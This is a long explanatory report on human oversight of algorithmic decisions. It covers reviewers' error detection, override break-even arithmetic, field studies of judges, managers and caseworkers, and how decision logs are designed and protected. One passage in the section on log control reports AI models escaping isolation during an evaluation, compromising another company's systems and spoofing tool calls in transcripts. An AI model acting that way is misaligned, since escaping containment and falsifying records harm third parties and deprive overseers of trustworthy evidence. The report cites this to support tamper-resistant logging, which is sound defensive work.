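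Training can raise sensitivity itself, at least for some tasks. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Their *d*′ rose by 0.36, with no significant change in their criterion. If the caseworker with a *d*′ of 1.39 improved by as much, the gain would be worthwhile but limited. She would catch only about 47 per cent of errors, up from 40, and her false override rate would fall from 5 to about 3 per cent.

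General training in AI may not be enough for reviewers to notice an algorithm's errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training might have reduced the harm without preventing it.

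Workload limits what any of these measures can achieve. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These strategies are sensible when time is short, but reviewers who use them may miss errors in parts of the work that the AI usually gets right.

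Long runs of correct outputs may be the hardest problem to design around. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program had come in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is unreliable. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, one person similarly described no longer paying close attention once the AI was doing a good job. The criterion also predicts a drop, because a sensible reviewer becomes more reluctant to intervene as errors become rarer. Better software will therefore tend to lower even a sensible reviewer's detection rate for the errors that remain.

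### Skills that reviewers stop using

Bainbridge's warning about operators who lose practice now has some support from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software that marks adenomas during the procedure does help doctors find them. In one randomised trial of 685 patients described by Sánchez, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent for doctors without it.

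A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI before and after it came into routine use. The doctors performed 795 of these in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

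The fall may mean that doctors lost skill, but patients in the later months may also have been healthier, or doctors may have chosen the AI for those they thought most likely to have adenomas. The study didn't assign patients at random, and it was too short to show whether the fall would continue or whether doctors would recover with practice. Sánchez found no other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI.

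People may also never learn a skill that the software supplies. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited the code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax. The agent's users understood their own programs less well than the chatbot's users did. Among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. An office that judged new caseworkers by their output alone could similarly miss a gap in their understanding until it asked them to check a difficult claim.

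### From the laboratory to a caseworker's desk

Short experiments need many errors to produce results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists cases from equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas a large Swedish screening trial found cancer in five or six women per thousand. Frequent errors can prompt participants to check more carefully, and a caseworker whose software is right for weeks at a time doesn't get that prompt. One programmer in the coding study, after failing a task in the first round, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. Detection across the whole group rose from 28 to 51 per cent between the rounds.

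Low stakes could bias the results the other way. Another participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Radiologists reading for an experiment know that their errors will not harm patients. Professionals may also work with colleagues, consult more records and postpone decisions, none of which a typical experiment allows. A laboratory detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in practice.

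Field studies give more varied results, but few measure whether reviewers notice errors. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. Only the child-welfare hotline came close to a natural test of whether experienced staff notice errors, and its workers followed the faulty scores less often.

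The Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women shows that a single laboratory figure can be misleading. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. They may well have missed some cancers because the AI didn't mark them, as the readers in Nottingham did. The number can't be calculated from the trial's totals, which combine the errors the AI caused with those it prevented.

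An organisation that wants to know how often its reviewers notice errors therefore has to measure this with their own cases, screen and workload. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, say that regulators can use checklists, which are simple but may not work, or proper experiments, which take a lot of resources and would have to cover many different settings. The benefits office could use a checklist to confirm that its caseworkers have had training and have an override button. To find out whether they would notice a payroll feed that ran two months late, it would have to show them some claims with old data, with enough ordinary claims in between that they stopped expecting it.

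## Whether human overrides improve the results

Researchers have studied human overrides in courts, hiring offices, shops and child protection, and have found that overrides improved results in some places and worsened them in others. Overrides can easily make an office's decisions worse overall, because a caseworker who notices wrong recommendations may overturn even more of the correct ones.

### The break-even rule

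Suppose the benefits software can only recommend "stop" or "pay". Overriding then always turns a wrong recommendation into a right decision and a correct one into a wrong decision. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the caseworker's detection rate and *f* her false override rate.

She misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong recommendations, which leaves errors in *e*(1 − *d*) of all claims. She also overturns a share *f* of the correct ones, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after her review is therefore

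*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without her it would be *e*, so her review reduces errors only if

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

The left side is the share of claims where she removes an error, and the right side is the share where she introduces one. Dividing both sides by *ef* shows that *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one.

If software is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, and a caseworker overrides 40 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of its correct ones, she leaves errors in 6 per cent of claims and adds errors in another 4.5 per cent. The total error rate is 10.5 per cent, slightly worse than the software alone, even though she catches 40 per cent of its errors. A colleague who catches the same share of errors but overrides only 2 per cent of the correct recommendations would reduce the error rate to 7.8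 per cent.

If the supplier then improves the software so that it errs 2 per cent of the time, the colleague's review raises the error rate to about 3.2 per cent.

| Software's error rate | Correct recommendations per wrong one | After the caseworker's review | After the colleague's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 49 | 6.1% | 3.2% |

The table holds both women's rates constant as the software improves. If they grew more reluctant to intervene as errors became rarer, they would do less harm but also less good.

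### When one mistake costs more than the other

The basic rule counts every error equally, but the imaginary office values wrongly stopping a payment at 2,400 euros and wrongly continuing one at 600. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs *A* and overriding a correct one costs *B*, review helps when

*edA* > (1 − *e*)*fB*.

For recommendations to stop a payment, *A* is 2,400 and *B* is 600. With software that errs 10 per cent of the time, *d*/*f* now has to exceed 2.25 instead of 9. The caseworker's ratio of 8 is well above this threshold. Among 1,000 such recommendations, she saves 40 families from a wrongful stop, worth 96,000 euros, and lets 45 invalid claims continue, at a cost of 27,000 euros. The office makes five more errors than it would without her but, by its own valuation, is still 69,000 euros better off.

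For recommendations to keep paying, the costs are reversed and *d*/*f* has to exceed 36. Even the colleague, whose ratio is 20, would do more harm than good. It can therefore be worth employing someone to check recommendations to stop paying, but not to have the same person check recommendations to continue.

With software that errs 2 per cent of the time, the colleague's review of 1,000 recommended stops gains 7,440 euros before counting the cost of her time. If she spends 17 minutes on each, as in the redundancy case, she needs about 283 hours. On these figures, her review saves money only if an hour of her time costs less than about 26 euros.

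### People, software and the two together

Laboratory studies can test the rule directly because the researchers know the right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples.

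People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing or drawing, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same kind of screen and participants and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

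| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the hotel reviews, people's overrides introduced four more errors per hundred than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. Meyer reports a similar pattern in research on decision support, where giving less knowledgeable users an aid can produce worse results than automating the decision, while experts gain little from the aid.

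Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 with studies of generative AI. From 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second finding, which matters most for automation, comes from a small part of the data.

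Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over unaided people. The studies that provided explanations may have differed in other ways. Both analyses also use a demanding standard, the better of the person and the AI, which researchers pick after seeing the scores, whereas an office must choose between them beforehand.

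Letting people override software may be worthwhile, even when it makes results somewhat less accurate, if they would otherwise refuse to use it. Sele and Chugunova tested this with 292 students in Zurich, who predicted how strangers had done in a maths test. Their article on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, reports that students who had to accept an estimate unchanged chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human adviser 66 per cent of the time. Letting students adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Because the students chose between two advisers, the experiment doesn't show how many office staff would reject advice altogether.

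*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) compares management by people, by an algorithm, and by an algorithm with human oversight. Its preliminary findings suggest that oversight can improve both the decisions and workers' trust, although some other experiments have had negative results.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outside the laboratory, researchers often cannot check whether an override was right, as with the defendants whom New York's judges jailed. They call this the *selective labels problem* because the outcome, or label, exists only for cases that people decided in a particular way.

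Suppose that software would release 100 particular defendants before trial. A judge also releases 100 people, but only 80 of them are on the software's list. Of those 80, 12 miss court or are arrested again, as do five of the other 20 she releases, so her misconduct rate is 17 per cent. The software's rate depends on how the 20 people on its list whom she jailed would have behaved. It would be 12 per cent if none of them had missed court or been arrested again, and 32 per cent if all of them had. The records alone therefore can't settle whether she did better than the software.

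This uncertainty can be large enough to make a study inconclusive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) filled in the missing outcomes for a group of bail judges with the best and worst cases. They found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

They narrowed this range as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York, by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases. For example, among defendants below a given risk score, judges who release 80 per cent might see misconduct from 15 per cent of those released, and judges who release 90 per cent might see 15.5 per cent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 per cent, an estimate for software that releases the whole group. The judge in the earlier example, at 17 per cent, did slightly worse.

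The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the line was extended. The extension is fairly safe here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several other ways of extending the line. They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so being strict or lenient did not by itself count against a judge.

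### Bail judges

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the people it would have detained and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. For nearly 70 per cent of judges, the overrides were no better than random.

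Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, so they had little of the information that a conversation might provide. But the report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness or a description of the charges, and the two groups of judges used these facts differently. In a survey, the more successful judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

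The successful judges were more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release, so some of their advantage may come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from better predictions about who would.

It would be difficult to let only the best judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify individual good judges, because the figures for any one judge were too imprecise. The good judges had similar experience and politics to the rest, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

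This evidence also comes from one city, and the wider evidence from courts is patchy. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, cites a review that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered.

### Hiring managers, merchants and sales planners

Similar losses appear in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, where half the staff left within about three months. The firms introduced a test that graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a higher grade went unhired.

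Hoffman and colleagues' data include 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average made hires who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. To check whether individual exceptions were wise, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Green and yellow applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red one did. In the firms that measured output, there was no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

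The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. They reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The comparison is still between managers who made many exceptions and managers who made few, so it doesn't establish that a manager who made none would have hired best.

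An experiment at an American car-parts retailer avoids most of these difficulties. The retailer's software flagged slow-selling products for removal, and its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha randomly assigned stores to follow or ignore the buyers' overrides, so they could see the result of both choices for the same product. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

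Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that buyers' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. New products have no sales history for software to learn from, while buyers often heard from suppliers which parts car dealers were ordering. Profitability fell overall because most of the stock was older, and the buyers overrode the software on those products too.

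*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide how much to stock. Their changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with no human intervention. One possible reason is that merchants supplied what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the software. However, the experiments concerned different decisions, so the difference between the earlier loss and this gain may have had other causes.

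*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a 2009 study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, sales planners' adjustments to computer forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy, probably because planners need a definite reason, such as a promotion, to make a large change. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

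*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) had already described the number of adjustments in these companies as excessive. In a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and Goodwin mention another poor reason for adjusting a forecast: the previous one was badly wrong. Last month's error may not help a planner predict next month.

### Child protection workers

The best-known case in favour of overrides is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, but the evidence from it is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 calls from the period when a fault distorted some of the screening tool's risk scores. The tool marked the cases it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it marked and 57 per cent of those it marked only because of the fault.

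The workers overrode 43 per cent of the wrong marks, but also many of the correct ones. By the break-even rule, most of their overrides would have been right only if at least about 40 per cent of the marks were wrong, which is unlikely because most scores were close to correct. But this calculation treats the corrected score as the right answer, and a worker may have a good reason to override even a correct score if the call describes nothing serious.

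The cases where the tool underestimated the risk are more persuasive. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and for 15 per cent of the rest. In the investigators' opinion, the workers had evidently found families who needed help. Nobody visited the families the workers left out, so it is impossible to say how many of them also needed help (the selective labels problem).

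Hospital records avoid this problem because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years.

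Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a result just inside the usual limit for statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). The teams got better at choosing which families to investigate, without investigating more of them or favouring those with high scores. Their notes contained more about siblings, custody and recent changes, and nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation, which the software had no access to.

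The trial compares workers with and without a score, and the law ruled out a third group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group as follows:

1. They ranked the children whose teams had no score by predicted risk, and marked the top 30 per cent for investigation, which was the usual share.
2. Where the workers had made the same choice as the ranking, they used the child's actual outcome.
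3. Where the workers had investigated but the ranking would not have, they assumed that leaving the family alone would have done no harm.
4. Where the ranking would have investigated but the workers had not, they assumed that a visit would have reduced the harm, and tried a range of values for the reduction.

The third assumption favours the software. Under realistic values, workers with the score still did slightly better than the ranking, but the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would outperform automation, which is plausible but a stronger claim than this estimate supports. The ranking was also a fairly weak comparison, because the software was built to advise people who had heard the allegation. A system that could read the allegation might do better.

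### Why the results differ

| Study | Facts available to people but not to the software | Outcomes researchers could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Details in a written report | Released defendants only; the rest estimated | Worse on average, better for 10% of judges |
| Hoffman and colleagues, hiring | Interviews and CVs | People hired only | Worse with more exceptions |
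| Kesavan and Kushwaha, product removal | Conversations with suppliers | Both choices, in different stores | Worse overall, better for new products |
| Kesavan and colleagues, sales forecasts | Merchants' knowledge of demand | Results with and without human changes | Better on average |
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | The current allegation | Hospital records for every child | Better than workers alone; no clear difference from software alone |

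People seem to need extra information to improve on the software, but having it isn't enough. The car-parts buyers did better than the software when they had heard something it had no access to, and worse when they hadn't. Hiring managers met the applicants and had plenty of extra information, yet those who relied on it most hired people who left sooner. An interview may leave a manager with a strong impression but little information about whether the applicant will stay.

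Differences in skill are the other part of the explanation, and an average hides them. If one benefits caseworker in ten removes more errors than she adds and the other nine do the opposite, human review will look useless in the office's overall figures. Ending all overrides would prevent the net harm done by the nine but would also lose the benefit of the tenth's corrections. The bail study suggests that identifying her would take far more cases than one person usually decides.

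People also need to find out when they were wrong, which selective labels make difficult for reviewers as well as researchers. A judge may learn that someone she released has committed a violent crime, but she can't learn whether someone she jailed would have behaved well. In the bail study, after a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, the less successful judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct.

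More pressure on judges doesn't seem to substitute for better information. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

A benefits caseworker has a similar problem. She learns that she wrongly stopped a payment only if the family appeals, and she will probably never learn that she wrongly let one continue. If the office investigated a random sample of both stopped and continued payments, it could tell her the results and would also have the figures it needs for the break-even rule.

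### What accuracy leaves out

An error rate depends on what the office counts as an error. The definition was unusually clear in the bail study, because the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several aims when sentencing. In business, accuracy may be the wrong target. Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate sales forecast doesn't necessarily bring more profit, since an error on a high-margin part can matter more than several on cheap ones.

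The people affected by errors can also change even when the number of errors stays the same. In Colorado, teams without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children than other children with similarly low predicted risk. With the score, the rates were comparable, although the study included only 170 Black children. The software was also biased, and relying on it alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have protected those children better.

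These studies also do not account for the harm caused by delay. Meyer notes that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, whereas a person needs several minutes for each. If a family qualifies for an allowance, a careful review that delays the first payment by three weeks does some harm even if it reaches the right answer, and neither the detection rate nor the error rate includes that harm.

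## What a decision log contains and what it can prove

To apply the break-even rule, an office has to know how often its software is wrong and what its caseworkers do when it is. Most offices would look for this in their decision logs. Households also need the log to contest a decision, and a regulator may need it to judge whether a person really made the decision. These readers need different facts, so a log that engineers designed to help them fix the software may be of little use to a family that has lost its allowance.

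### One claim, field by field

In the redundancy case, the caseworker overrode a recommendation to stop a family's allowance. Suppose the office also hides each recommendation until the caseworker has entered a first view of her own. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 4417, monthly review | Software |
| Inputs | Payroll figure of 5,200 euros for February, received 3 March; address and bank records with their dates | Software |
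| Model version | Model 3.2; threshold 0.8; wrongful stop valued at 2,400 euros | Software |
| Recommendation and confidence | Stop; probability 0.86; produced at 10:14 | Software |
| Display | Payroll summary from 10:14; employer's letter from 10:17; bank statement from 10:20; recommendation from 10:24 | Software |
| First view | Continue, fairly sure, 10:23 | Caseworker |
| Final decision | Continue paying, 10:31 | Caseworker |
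| Reason | "February figure includes a single redundancy payment. See employer's letter." | Caseworker |
| Time spent | 17 minutes with the file open | Software |
| Later outcome | June: a random check confirms that the household qualified | Another member of staff |

The inputs field holds copies of the figures as they stood that morning. If it held only a link to the payroll record and the employer corrected that record in April, an investigator in May would find an ordinary income and no explanation for the 0.86.

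The model field needs to record the threshold as well as the version number. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a bank transaction that scores 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator then has to ask whether the score or the threshold was wrong. Many logs hold enough information to reproduce the model's output, but not enough to judge whether the office had the right data or a suitable model.

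The display field shows what the caseworker could have known, which matters if the office later blames her for missing the letter. This record matters even more when software writes part of the file. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, the UK Home Office uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and such a summary can leave out facts relevant to the caseworker's decision. If a log kept the interview transcript but not the summary, it would suggest that she had read things she may never have seen.

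Recording the caseworker's first view makes it possible to measure how much the software influences her. Suppose her first view differs from the recommendation on 40 claims, and she switches to the recommendation on 30 of them. An ordinary log would show only the ten overrides. The extra field shows that she switches in three-quarters of disagreements. Whether she is right to switch depends on how many of those 30 recommendations were correct, which the field doesn't show. A hurried caseworker might also learn to click any first view just to reach the next screen.

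The outcome field starts empty. If the office waited for appeals to fill it, it would stay empty for most claims, so someone has to investigate a random sample of claims.

An entry that mentions model 3.2 is useful only if someone can still find out what model 3.2 was. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, such as this entry, from records *about* it, such as its training data, tests, risk assessments and staff manuals. The paper draws on Cobbe, Lee and Singh's 2021 proposal for *reviewability*, which covers the whole process around an algorithm, including how an organisation commissioned, built and monitored it. Under this approach, a record should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who asks for it. For example, the family in the redundancy case could use about three lines of the entry above,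 while the supplier's engineers would want the inputs from thousands of entries, without the names.

### What a person has to write

Software fills six of the ten fields without any effort from the caseworker. These records are precise, but they cover only what a computer can detect. For example, the log can show that the employer's letter was on screen for three minutes before she opened the bank statement, but not whether she read the letter.

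Only the caseworker can supply the reason for a decision. Her written reason is weaker evidence in one respect, because she can leave out her real reason or think of a more presentable one afterwards. But a good reason includes a specific fact and where to find it, so a colleague can check it without having to trust her. If she writes "see employer's letter", the colleague can read the letter, whereas "evidence supports continuing" doesn't identify any evidence to check.

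A drop-down list of reasons would be quicker to fill in and easier to count, but it would have no entry for circumstances nobody foresaw, and noticing those is a large part of why the office employs her. A list with a free-text box for anything unusual is probably the best compromise, provided she isn't reprimanded for choosing "other".

Writing log entries takes time, so an office may not want the same detail for every claim. Solozobov proposes three levels, from the required fields alone to everything in the schema. The benefits office could ask for a written reason on every stop and on a random tenth of the decisions to keep paying. If it asked for reasons only where the caseworker disagreed with the software, it would have none for the families whose payments she wrongly agreed to stop.

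### What an optimiser's log contains

An automated optimiser has no first view, reviewer or written reason to record. Its log holds the state it measured, the objective and constraints in force, the options it compared and the action it took. The cooling plant and the automated version of the benefits office would produce entries like these:

| Field | Cooling plant, one cycle | Benefits office, one claim |
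|---|---|---|
| State | Hall at 23.8°C; all sensor readings at 14:05 | Probability 0.86; payroll figure received 3 March |
| Objective | Least energy over the next hour | Expected gain: 180 euros from stopping |
| Constraints | Peak no higher than 27°C | 14 days' notice; at most 40 stops a week |
| Options | Four settings; switching a chiller off ruled out at 27.4°C | Stop or pay; claim ranked 31st of 70 |
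| Action | Faster fans | Stop; letter sent |
| Result | 458 kWh used; peak of 25.4°C | Unknown |

The plant's software had forecast 455 kWh, and within an hour its engineers can see that the forecast was nearly right. At one action every five minutes, they get more than 8,000 such comparisons a month. If the forecasts become consistently too high or too low, a sensor has probably drifted or the model has become outdated. The benefits office does not get regular results like these.

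Either entry is better than a caseworker's sentence for showing which rule the software applied. Anyone with the same version and the same inputs can rerun a conventional optimiser and should get the same action. But the entry records the objective without the reasons for it. A family that wants to know why the office values a wrongful stop at 2,400 euros has to look for the reasons in the records about the system, if anyone wrote them down.

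The log also needs to record cases where the optimiser took no action. Thirty households passed the threshold that week and kept their money only because of the cap. If the office recorded only the 40 stops, nobody could later check whether the ranking had treated similar families alike.

AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks, are harder to record because they may handle the same request differently each time, so an investigator can't rely on running the agent again. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe a log for agents that write software. It records the prompts, which model the user asked for and which one answered, and every call to another program with its arguments and results. It also links these sessions to the finished code change and to the name of the person who owns it. Without this link, they argue, a transcript is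 "only a pile of logs". In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a link from the agent's session to the letter that the family received.

Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells this kind of software, and they describe a design without reporting how it performs. An agent's recorded reasoning also has a similar weakness to the caseworker's sentence, because the agent wrote that reasoning itself.

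### Who controls the log

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If the caseworker notices on Thursday that her Monday entry has the wrong date, she adds a correction that refers to it, and both stay in the log.

Software can make tampering visible with a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

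*h*ₙ = hash(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If a manager later changes "continue" to "stop" in entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one included in entry 501. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, or delete the most recent entries. To guard against this, the office could send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside auditor each evening.

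These techniques protect a record only after someone has made it, so a hash chain protects a false reason as well as a true one. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

The system that makes or recommends decisions shouldn't be the only one to write the log, partly because its decisions and its logging can fail together. If a fault makes a benefits office's software stop payments twice, the same fault may prevent it from recording the second round. The office can catch this by having the payment system keep its own list of stopped payments. If the log shows 40 stops in a week and the payment system shows 43, three families have lost money through decisions missing from the log.

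An office that uses AI agents also has to consider that they might interfere with the record. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were meant to stay isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation escaped and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the incident, which found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Their design keeps session logs where the agent can't reach them, and a separate platform blocks any change that arrives without a valid record.

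People also have motives to interfere with records. One respondent to a survey by Chappidi and colleagues described co-workers "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" and reversing them after the audit. A KPI, or key performance indicator, is a target by which an employer measures work. An append-only log of those changes would have shown both the changes and their reversal. It would also keep personal data that the office may have a duty to erase, so names and health details are better stored separately, with only a reference in the log.

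### What an override rate leaves open

The override rate is the simplest figure to calculate from a log. Suppose a caseworker handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 40, or 4 per cent. If the software was wrong on 50, she may have caught 40 of its mistakes and left every correct recommendation alone, or she may have missed all 50 and overturned 40 correct recommendations. Her detection rate could be anything from zero to 80 per cent, and the log would still show an override rate of 4 per cent.

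An office can estimate how often a caseworker catches wrong recommendations by seeding her caseload with claims whose recommendations it knows are wrong. If she catches 15 of 50 seeded claims, her detection rate on them is 30 per cent, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 44 per cent. A rise to 20 out of 50 in the next quarter might therefore be luck. The log should mark seeded claims in a field that caseworkers can't see, so that analysts can leave them out of the ordinary override rate.

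The two figures become much more informative together. Let *o* be the override rate, *d* the detection rate and *e* the software's error rate. She removes errors from a share *ed* of all claims. The rest of her overrides, *o* − *ed*, must have fallen on correct recommendations, so they add errors. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *o* ÷ 2*d*.

With an override rate of 4 per cent and a detection rate of 30 per cent, the software has to be wrong on more than 6.7 per cent of claims before her work improves the total:

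| Software's error rate | Errors removed per 1,000 claims | Errors added per 1,000 claims | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12 | 28 | 16 more errors |
| 6.7% | 20 | 20 | No change |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 20 fewer errors |

With the same log entries, the caseworker could be helping or doing harm, depending on an error rate that the log doesn't contain. The office has to estimate that rate by investigating a random sample of claims. Because her detection rate is also uncertain, the break-even point could be anywhere between about 4.6 and 10.5 per cent. This calculation counts all errors equally and assumes that she catches real errors as often as planted ones, which may not be true if the planted ones are easier to spot.

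Time is easier to interpret. A caseworker who closes 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. If a proper review of a file takes several minutes, she can't have properly reviewed most of them, whatever reasons she typed. The log should still record the time for each case, because an average doesn't show how she divided her time. She might have spent 20 seconds on each of 290 cases and reviewed the other ten carefully, for 38 minutes each.

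Timestamps can rule out a review if very little time passed between opening the file and recording the decision. A long interval is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was at lunch.

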